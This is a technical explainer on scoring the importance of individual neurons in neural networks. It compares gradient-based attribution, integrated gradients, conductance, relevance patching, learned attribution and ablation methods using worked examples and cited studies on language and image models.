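(c × h) × (1/c × ∂m/∂h) = h × ∂m/∂h

Neuron 3's score is 0.2 whether it is computed as 0.4 × 0.5 or as 4 × 0.05. Llama's gated neurons allow the same rescaling of w_in and the output vector, and for them c can also be negative. With c = −1, the derivative changes sign but the product does not. The sign of a gated neuron's derivative therefore does not show whether the neuron's activation on this input supports the answer, but the sign of the product does, to a first approximation.

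*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a simple case in which a derivative is misleading if it isn't multiplied by the change in the neuron's activation. An earlier measure, "internal influence", averages the derivative over a range of inputs but omits this multiplication. Suppose a neuron's activation is h = −x and the network's output is m = h. Raising the input x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, yet the neuron's internal influence is +1.

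The product also has a meaning of its own, as an estimate of what ablation would do. Hold the rest of the layer fixed and treat m as a function of one activation. If that activation changes from h to a nearby value u, then

m(u) ≈ m(h) + (u − h) × ∂m/∂h

Setting u = 0 and rearranging gives the estimated loss from removing the neuron:

m(h) − m(0) ≈ h × ∂m/∂h

On a plot of m against h, this means extending the tangent at the neuron's current activation to h = 0. The estimate is exact if the curve is straight, as it is for neuron 3. If the curve bends, the estimate can be too low or too high. It would be too low for neuron 1 if h₂ were 0.6 instead of 1. The sum would be 1.6, still above the cap, so neuron 1 would still score 0, but removing it would lower m by 0.4. The estimate is too high for m = ReLU(h − 1) at h = 1.1, where the product is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1 but removing the neuron lowers m by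 only 0.1.

The replacement value does not have to be zero. If h′ is the same neuron's activation on a contrasting text, the estimated loss from putting h′ in place of h is

m(h) − m(h′) ≈ (h − h′) × ∂m/∂h

For the agreement example, h and the derivative come from a run on "The parents", and h′ from a run on "The parent". Interpretability researchers call this method attribution patching. It takes two forward passes, one for each text, and one backward pass (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). As with ablation by a contrasting text, a neuron that is equally active on both texts scores zero.

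Subtracting a baseline also keeps the score the same when the zero point of the measurement scale shifts. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model that takes temperatures in Fahrenheit and is then adapted to Celsius. The scores should not change, but multiplying the temperature by the derivative would change them because the two scales have different zeros. Multiplying the difference between the temperature and a baseline temperature by the derivative gives the same score on both scales.

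### Saturation and integrated gradients

Multiplying each neuron's activation by the metric's derivative with respect to that activation gives neurons 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, even though neurons 1 and 2 together contribute 1 of the metric's total of 1.2. Removing the neurons one at a time gives the same scores, because when either neuron 1 or neuron 2 is removed, the other still contributes the full 1.

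A derivative can miss an input's contribution when the output saturates, meaning that it no longer responds to an input that helped bring it to its current value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) demonstrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which equals min(1, s). As s rises from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative at s = 2 is zero, so a score based on that derivative gives s no credit for the rise.

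Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over a range of values. They devised it for the inputs of a network, such as pixels, but the formula also works on a hidden layer. It starts with every neuron at a baseline activation h′ and moves all of them in a straight line to their actual activations, while α goes from 0 to 1:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂hᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at h′ + α(h − h′)

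With a baseline of zero, the activations in the example are α, α and 0.4α. The derivative for neurons 1 and 2 is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where their sum hits the cap, and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. The derivative for neuron 3 is 0.5 throughout. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2.

The scores add up to 1.2, exactly the difference between m at the actual activations and m at the baseline. They add up to this difference for any metric that is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. When α increases by dα, neuron i changes by (hᵢ − h′ᵢ)dα, and m changes by the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's change times the derivative of m with respect to that neuron. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the total change in m, which therefore equals the sum of the scores. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information past each feed-forward block, so the scores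 of one block's neurons add up to the full change in m only if the stream's contribution is included.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300, and Arora and colleagues use 10. Too few steps cause errors. If the example used five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the derivative for neuron 1 would be 1 at two of them. Neurons 1 and 2 would each score 0.4 instead of 0.5, and the total would be 1.0.

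Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the same total differently. To compute them, we start with every neuron at its baseline, switch the neurons on one by one, credit each with the resulting change in m, and average over all possible orders. Whichever of neurons 1 and 2 comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. Neuron 3 gets 0.2 in every order. These values match those from integrated gradients because neurons 1 and 2 are symmetric. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits the whole change to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values give each variable half. They call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for a real layer, because n neurons have n! possible orders.

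Both methods identify the pair of neurons that activation times derivative misses, but neither shows how the two neurons interact. The table below compares three metrics that all equal 1 when h₁ = h₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero.

| Metric | Activation × derivative | Loss from removing one neuron | Integrated gradients and Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h₁ + h₂): either is enough | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
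| (h₁ + h₂)/2: each adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| h₁ × h₂: both are needed | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 can belong to a neuron whose removal would not affect the output or to one that is necessary for the output. In this table, activation times derivative distinguishes the three cases and matches the effect of removing one neuron. But its scores add up to 0, 1 and 2, while the metric is 1 in all three cases.

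Researchers disagree about whether scores should add up. Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by listing conditions that a fair attribution should meet and looking for formulas that satisfy them. The conditions include the summation property, a score of zero for any variable that does not affect the function, and identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. They add that interchangeable variables with equal values and equal baselines should receive equal scores, and argue that integrated gradients is the only path-based method that meets this condition. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove new results from other sets of conditions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026),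 these results do not settle the matter either, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends integrated gradients for hidden layers, acknowledges that people disagree about which conditions are common sense. One commenter rejects the summation property and doubts that any sensible method can have it. Someone replied that the property normalises the scores, and that numbers without any bound would hardly be attributions. The worked example gives the commenter some support, because the scores of neurons 1 and 2 add up to the correct loss from removing both, but neither score equals the loss from removing that neuron alone.

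### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that when people assign blame, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For an image classifier, they represent absence with a black image, for which the network's prediction is nearly neutral. A hidden layer has no equally obvious neutral state, and researchers choose among the same values used for ablation, such as zero or the average activation over a dataset.

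Changing the baseline from zero to the average activation can reduce a neuron's score to zero. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each have an average activation of 0.5. Their sum at that baseline is already 1, so the whole path to the actual activations lies on the flat part of the curve. Integrated gradients then gives each neuron a score of 0, compared with 0.5 from a baseline of zero. Both results are correct, because the pair has a large effect on the output relative to zero activation but none relative to its average activation.

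Apollo Research describe another problem with using average activations as the baseline. Because the layers are nonlinear, setting every neuron in one layer to its average usually does not put the next layer at its own average. The scores for one layer are then inconsistent with those for the next. They conclude that they have no principled way to choose a baseline.

### Conductance

Integrated gradients on a hidden layer moves the activations in a straight line, through combinations that the network might never produce. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, moves the input instead and lets the network compute the activations. It measures how much of the attribution to the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on flows through a given neuron:

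Cond(h) = the sum over k of (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂h × ∂h/∂xₖ dα

Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute, since it requires the derivative of the neuron with respect to every input as well as the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over the inputs is simply the rate at which h changes as α increases. The formula then shortens to

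Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂h × dh/dα dα

To calculate conductance, the software moves the input in small steps, multiplies the neuron's change in activation at each step by the derivative there, and adds up the products. Conductance has the summation property too, for the same reason as integrated gradients. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues measured run times of 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100 on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The single-step score, derivative times difference from the baseline, took 14 seconds, although they note that better batching would speed up their own method.

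To apply conductance to the worked example, suppose that a single input x rises from 0 to 1 and drives the neurons as follows:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = x, h₃ = 0.4x

At x = 1 the activations are 1, 1 and 0.4, as before, but neuron 1 does not become active until x = 0.5. The sum h₁ + h₂ reaches the cap at x = 2/3, when h₁ is 1/3 and h₂ is 2/3, and further increases in either neuron do not affect m. The conductances are therefore 0.33, 0.67 and 0.2. Neuron 2 gets twice as much credit as neuron 1 because it rose earlier along the path from the baseline, although the two are interchangeable at the actual input.

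Recent work on language models mostly uses variants, and Arora and colleagues explain how they differ. "IG-inputs" also moves the input, but it averages the derivative first and then multiplies by the neuron's total change in activation. In the example, the derivative for neurons 1 and 2 is 1 for the first two-thirds of the path, so both score 0.67. The scores now add up to 1.53 instead of 1.2. Arora and colleagues consider this a misspecified form of conductance, but a reasonable approximation when the activations change at a steady rate.

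"IG-activations" treats the neuron like an input and moves its activation from the baseline to its actual value. The result depends on whether the other neurons' activations move with it. If the whole layer moves, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, as above. If only one neuron's activation moves and the others stay at their actual values, the integral is exactly the effect of ablating that neuron, so neurons 1 and 2 score 0. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the removal of a single input as an integral of this form. Studies that report a neuron's "integrated gradients" may therefore have measured different things.

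### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) avoids the repeated passes by changing the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that redistributes a network's output backwards among its units. Arora and colleagues developed the same technique at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual feed-forward neurons.

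Ancona and colleagues had shown that several attribution methods follow the ordinary chain rule except at the nonlinearities, where each method uses its own value for the slope:

- Activation times derivative uses f′(z), the slope at the actual value.
- LRP, in the version they analyse, uses f(z)/z, the slope of a line from the origin to the actual point on the curve.
- DeepLIFT uses [f(z) − f(z′)]/(z − z′), the slope of a line from the baseline point to the actual point.

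RelP extends the idea behind LRP to the components of a transformer. It writes each nonlinear operation as its input times a factor and treats that factor as a constant in the backward pass.

| Operation | Output | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | z × σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1 | Freeze σ(z) |
| Normalisation | The residual stream's vector divided by its overall size | Freeze the size |
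| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other positions | Freeze the weights |
| Gate | a × b | Halve the derivative |

For example, Swish(2) is about 1.76. Its true slope there is about 1.09, so input times derivative would give 2.18, while input times the frozen factor σ(2), which is about 0.88, gives 1.76. Using the true derivative causes a larger error at normalisation. Doubling every coordinate of the residual stream leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged, so the scores of the coordinates just before the last normalisation would add up to about zero, whatever the metric is. Freezing the size makes them add up to m. The halving at the gate corrects for double counting. If a = 2 and b = 3, the product is 6, but a times its derivative and b times its derivative are each 6, so they add up to 12.

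The score of a neuron is its activation times the result of the modified backward pass, written ρ:

RelP = h × ρ, or (h − h′) × ρ with a contrasting text

Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if there is a contrasting text. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores measured from zero have the summation property. The proof requires that the model's layers have no constant terms, since a constant would account for part of the total. The proof also does not, in general, carry over to contrasting texts, because the frozen factors come from the original text and would have been different for the other text.

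The number ρ is no longer the derivative of the real network's output. For example, freezing the attention weights removes any effect a neuron has by changing the attention weights in later blocks. A neuron that affects the output only in this way gets a ρ of zero, even though its true derivative may be large.

The scores can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to LRP and DeepLIFT, and the worked example shows that it applies to frozen factors too. If we treat min(1, s) as a single nonlinearity, with s = 2, its frozen factor is 1/2 and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If we instead write the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the ReLU receives −1 and is inactive, so its factor is 0. Neurons 1 and 2 then score 0, and the constant 1 receives their share of the output. Freezing therefore removes the effect of saturation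 in some networks but not in others that compute the same function. More generally, f(z)/z equals f′(z) for a ReLU, so freezing a ReLU leaves its derivative unchanged.

The next table lists the scores for the worked example, calculated with a baseline of zero, and the computation needed to score every neuron in a layer on one text.

| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
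| Activation × derivative | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Removing one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 forward per neuron, plus 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward per step |
| Conductance, for the input x above | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward per step |
| Frozen factors, cap as one nonlinearity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
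| Frozen factors, cap built from a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

### From pruning to current studies

Multiplying a unit's activation by a derivative began as a way to make networks smaller. In 1988, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky wanted to find the units that a trained network could do without, so they defined a unit's relevance as the increase in the network's error when the unit is removed. To avoid removing every unit in turn, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient that is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is absent, and took the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient. By the chain rule, this derivative is the unit's activation times the derivative of the error with respect to the activation.

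A year later, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla pruned individual weights with a method they named Optimal Brain Damage. At the end of training, the error is close to a minimum and its first derivatives are close to zero, so they used the second-order term of the approximation, ½ × w² × ∂²E/∂w², where E is the error and w is the weight. This term would not help with the saturated neurons in the worked example, because the second derivative is also zero on the flat part of the curve.

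Researchers still use the first-order score, largely because it takes little compute. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, chose it over integrated gradients, which requires several passes per example and so takes a lot of compute when scoring every neuron in a large model. In seven open models, they averaged each neuron's score over the training examples for a task. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* uses the same product, but takes the highest value across the token positions in a text before combining texts. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) includes the first-order score among six attribution methods.

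Both the legal and the cultural study use the probability of the correct answer as the metric, and probabilities saturate. The derivative of a probability P with respect to its own logit is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P = 0.99. A neuron's score therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident, even if the neuron's effect on the logits stays the same. Shrikumar and colleagues avoided this by scoring neurons against the logits instead of the probabilities, and using the difference between two logits also avoids it.

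Other recent studies keep the first-order formula but replace the derivative. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) estimates the effect of adding a fixed amount δ to a neuron, which to first order is δ times the derivative. It modifies the derivative with LRP rules, arguing that ordinary gradients are unstable in deep networks. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) study how subject–verb agreement develops during training, and rank neurons by RelP measured from zero. Their metric amounts to the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They call the method a "hypothesis generator", and intervene on the top-ranked neurons to check that these neurons affect the model's choice of verb.

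## How well the scores predict the effect of changing a neuron

Activation times derivative estimates how the metric would change if a neuron's activation changed. A researcher can check the estimate by changing the activation and running the network again, which is called activation patching when the new activation comes from a contrasting text. Each check takes a forward pass, so checking every activation is rarely possible. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single text of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced the method of that name as a fast approximation to activation patching.

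Kramár and colleagues compared the approximation with real patching in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the original text gave the city as Barcelona and left the country blank, and the contrasting text did the same for Beijing. For each neuron at each token position, they replaced the activation in the Barcelona run with the one from the Beijing run and recorded how much the log probability of "Spain" changed. They then compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking by estimated effect. The approximation found most of the important components with far less computation than the other methods they tried, but some components with large effects had scores near zero, which they traced to two causes.

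### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention block compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position. A function called softmax turns the results into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the block takes from each earlier position. With only two earlier positions, the weight on the first is σ(d), where d is the first comparison result minus the second. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

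Suppose that d is 6 on the original text and that patching one key would lower it to −2. The attention weight starts at 0.998, where the slope of the curve is about 0.0025. Extending the tangent predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, but the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, as attention moves elsewhere. A derivative would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of patching this key.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the derivative only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes for all the keys and queries together. The correction removed many of the misses among keys and queries. It does not change the scores of feed-forward neurons, so one that acts by shifting saturated attention in a later block can still score too low. A feed-forward neuron's own nonlinearity can cause a similar problem,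 but measuring the activation after the nonlinearity, as Kramár and colleagues did, avoids it.

The second cause of error is cancellation. A neuron can affect the output directly, through the vector it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose patching a neuron has a direct effect of +1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the derivative overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

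To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the derivatives that flow through that layer. They then average the absolute values of the scores, leaving out the neuron's own layer, for which the score is zero. Suppose that the network in the example has 11 layers and that the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 1, and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.01. The average is (1 + 9 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.11, so the neuron no longer disappears from the ranking. The average is close to the true effect of 0.1 only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

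Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose ranks this correction improved most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so other effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects cannot explain the improvement in its rank. The correction mattered less when they averaged scores over many text pairs, because a neuron whose effects cancel on one pair often has a clear effect on another.

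### Known neurons and shuffled groups

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues tested whether activation times derivative picks out 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had identified earlier that year. These neurons take part in addition, including sums about hours, months and weekdays. Shilov and colleagues ran 256 prompts of each type, averaged the absolute value of each neuron's score, and checked how many of the 28 were among the top 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

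| Type of prompt | Known neurons | Known neurons in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

Forty neurons chosen at random would include, on average, fewer than 0.1 addition neurons. The score is clearly informative, but it left 11 of the 28 addition neurons outside the top 40. Weekdays did better partly because only 15 weekday neurons were known, and 15 fit into 40 places more easily than 28 do. Known neurons filled fewer of the 40 places for weekdays than for addition.

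The known neurons are also an imperfect standard. Feucht and colleagues trained a method to find directions in the layer's activity that carry the calculation, then selected neurons whose output vectors point along those directions, rather than removing neurons one at a time. The result therefore shows that two quite different methods largely agree. The 26 other neurons in the weekday list may be false alarms, or the earlier method may have missed them.

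In a second test, Shilov and colleagues compared how useful eight scores were for finding groups of neurons that work together. For each score, they took the five highest-ranked neurons in every layer on each of about a million prompts. They then used software to group neurons that repeatedly ranked this high on the same prompts, and tested the groups by ablation on 852,263 prompts.

A prompt counts as "explained" if a single group passes three tests in at least one layer. The tests use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed and is zero if they have not changed.

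- Setting the group's neurons to zero changes the probabilities substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting all the feed-forward neurons in the same layers to zero also changes them substantially. Otherwise these layers would contribute little that needs explaining.
- Keeping the group and setting the others to zero leaves the probabilities nearly the same (at most 0.2).

In the last two tests, a few neurons that rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts stay active. "Explained" therefore means that a small group of neurons accounts for what one or more layers contribute to a prediction. The rest of the network still runs normally, and its part in the prediction may remain unexplained.

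| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained by up to 10,000 groups |
|---|---|
| Activation × derivative of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| The same, with standardised activations | 9.04% |
| Activation × derivative for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × derivative for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Derivative alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
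| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

With ten thousand groups, some could pass the tests by luck, and a group with one very influential neuron might pass whatever its other members are. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues took the groups found with activation times derivative and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. Every group kept its size and its layers, and every neuron appeared as often as before. The shuffled groups still explained 2.91% of prompts, so only about 7 of the 9.94 percentage points depend on having the right neurons together. For the derivative alone, the margin over the shuffled groups is 3.4 points, about half as much.

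None of the scores that ignore the derivative did better than shuffling. One of them, activation times the length of the output vector, measures how large a vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Like activation times derivative, it does not depend on the neuron's scale. It explained hardly any more prompts than activation alone, which suggests that dependence on scale was not the main problem with activation. A neuron can add a large vector in a direction that does not affect the next word, and only the derivative accounts for that.

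This is good evidence for combining the two factors, but it is indirect for individual neurons because it tests the whole procedure, including the grouping. A score could rank single neurons accurately and still produce poor groups.

### Benchmark comparisons

Aaron Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare attribution methods on the same tasks. Each method ranks a network's components, or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the activity of the rest with their activity on a contrasting text. Faithfulness is the fraction of the task metric that remains, scaled so that replacing everything gives 0 and the intact network gives 1. One of the benchmark's two measures is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across different sizes of the kept set, so lower is better.

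Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching (RelP) on the benchmark's five Llama 3.1 tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and compared its results with those published for other methods.

| Method | Average distance from full faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching on connections | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs on connections | 0.10 |
| IG-activations on connections | 0.16 |
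| Attribution patching on components | 0.45 |
| Random order | 0.74 |

On average, RelP ties with ordinary attribution patching, although Arora and colleagues call it the best-performing method on the benchmark. RelP did clearly better on the harder of two sets of science questions (0.15 against 0.18, where lower is better) and worse on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11). Averaging the derivative over several steps, as the two integrated-gradients methods do, did not improve on the single derivative here. Ranking connections instead of components made a much larger difference than any refinement of the derivative.

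The benchmark's components are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so these results are limited evidence about single neurons. Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients at the level of neurons, using subject–verb agreement. RelP selected smaller sets of neurons that reproduced the model's behaviour equally well. They did not include the ordinary derivative in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from RelP's altered backward pass and how much a single unaltered pass would have achieved.

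### Learned attribution

Another approach is to learn the scores by training. Aryaman Arora, the lead author of the RelP experiments on neurons, also led this work, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September 2026. Every component starts with a score s of zero. At each training step, the software draws a random number k, the number of components to keep, and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1:

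α = σ(s + c), with c chosen so that all the values of α add up to k

It then runs the network with each component's activity blended:

activity used = α × activity the network computes + (1 − α) × activity on the contrasting text

A loss function measures how well the blended network still gives the original answer, and a backward pass computes how to adjust the scores to improve it. The number of components kept, k, varies from step to step, so a component gets a high score if keeping it helps at many values of k. The method is named after Russian nesting dolls because the components kept for a small k are always among those kept for a larger one.

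The method is closely related to the earlier formulas. Its gradient at the first step equals the difference in activity times the derivative, calculated in the blended network, and after one step of simple training its expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further steps can correct errors in these estimates because the loss depends on how the network behaves when it loses many components together.

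Arora, Acharya and colleagues report a score of 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the next entry. The leaderboard uses the benchmark's other measure, the average faithfulness over selections of different sizes, for which higher is better. The intact network would score 1, so 5.6 means the selected components favour the correct answer several times more strongly than the whole network does. This can happen when the selection leaves out components that oppose the answer. The method is therefore good at finding components that promote an answer, but a faithful, smaller version of the network would score close to 1. The average distance from 1 here is at least 4.6, much worse than for the random order in the comparison above.

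The paper acknowledges that this measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large selections. It therefore adds a second measure, which counts how often the selected components rank the original answer above the contrasting one and gives more weight to small selections. On this second measure, the learned scores did better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Sampling small values of k more frequently put them ahead but lowered their average faithfulness.

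In the paper, training the learned method on single neurons took 5,000 steps, each with at least one backward pass, while attribution patching on 300 text pairs would take 300 backward passes. On the official benchmark, the paper describes the learned method as using less compute than its competitors, and older methods that learn a separate mask for each size use about 50 times as much compute as it does. Training also gives each component one score for a whole task, so the scores can't show which neurons mattered on a particular text unless someone trains the method on that text.

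The learned ranking agreed well with the ranking from real patching. The weaker derivative-based methods agreed with it for attention heads but not for feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons. This may be because patching a whole block changes thousands of activations at once, and a straight-line estimate is less reliable for large changes. If so, derivatives should be more accurate for single neurons than for whole blocks.

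### Shortlists and missed neurons

Kramár and colleagues expect the same pattern. They advise using derivatives for neurons and attention heads but considering real patching for whole layers. For neurons, they recommend ordinary attribution patching when averaging over many text pairs, and the version with both corrections for a single pair. Derivatives may also work better with a metric such as the difference between two logits than with a log probability, because the logit difference is a linear function of the network's final scores.

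Even under good conditions, their evidence supports only the ranking of neurons. They did not test whether the estimated size of an effect matches its true size, or count how many highly ranked neurons turn out to have little effect. A claim that a particular neuron changed a particular decision, or by how much, therefore has to be tested by actually changing the neuron. The derivative is useful for choosing which neurons to test. For a text of 100 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, testing the 1,000 activations with the highest scores takes 1,000 forward passes, instead of the roughly 46 million needed to test them all.

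Testing a neuron that the score ranks too high wastes one of these passes but reveals the mistake, whereas a neuron ranked too low is never tested. The researcher may then credit the decision to the neurons on the shortlist, or remove those neurons to suppress a behaviour and find that it persists. A shortlist is especially weak evidence that no neuron does a certain job, because a behaviour may depend on a few neurons that the score missed. Shilov and colleagues make this point about their own groups.

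Kramár and colleagues put an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any neuron that the ranking missed, without testing each neuron individually. They set aside the highest-ranked neurons, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with the average effect of subsets that do not. They calculate the limit from these differences, assuming that the effects of different neurons roughly add up.

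That assumption fails for neurons 1 and 2 in the worked example, because the output changes only when both are removed. Their scores of zero would be correct in a test that changes one neuron at a time, so even a perfect estimate of single-neuron effects would miss their joint effect.

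## Removing single neurons

Ablation measures the effect of removing a neuron, which a derivative can only estimate. Two researchers can still remove the same neuron and reach opposite conclusions, because they replaced its activation with different values or checked different parts of the network's behavior for damage.

### The replacement value

Researchers can replace a neuron's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampled ablation). An invented example uses two ReLU neurons in a classifier of room photographs. The first has an activation of 10 on the 10% of images that show a bed and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. The second has an activation of 5 on every image. The table shows how each kind of ablation changes their activations.

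| Ablation | Bed neuron, images with a bed | Bed neuron, other images | Constant neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | No change | −5 |
| Mean | −9 | +1 | No change |
| Resampled from a random image | −10 in 90% of draws | +10 in 10% of draws | No change |

If later layers rely on the constant neuron's fixed output, zero ablation will do a lot of damage, while mean ablation and resampling will do none. The network depends on this output, but the output carries no information about the image. For the bed neuron, zero ablation affects only images that show a bed. Mean ablation also adds a weak false "bed" signal to every other image, and resampling sometimes adds a strong one, so both can cause errors on images where the neuron is normally inactive.

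Real networks show both patterns. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing the maps' activations with their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A possible reason, illustrated by the bed neuron, is that a ReLU unit may often output zero but rarely output its mean.

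In 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2. A handful of values in that model's residual stream are enormous and nearly the same for every text. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference. These values are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons, but they behave like the constant neuron in the table. Zero ablation is therefore the right test of whether the network needs a component, and mean or resampled ablation is the right test of whether the component carries information about the input.

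### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the most selective units are also the most important. Their units were single neurons in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and whole feature maps in two convolutional networks. They measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

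Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, selective feature maps were no more important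 than others. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying such units to understand networks could be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is a poor measure of a single unit's importance. They removed single feature maps from AlexNet, a convolutional network that they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a feature map in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and accuracy on bedrooms by 15%. Removing another, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. No single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%, yet for more than half of the feature maps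 in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%.

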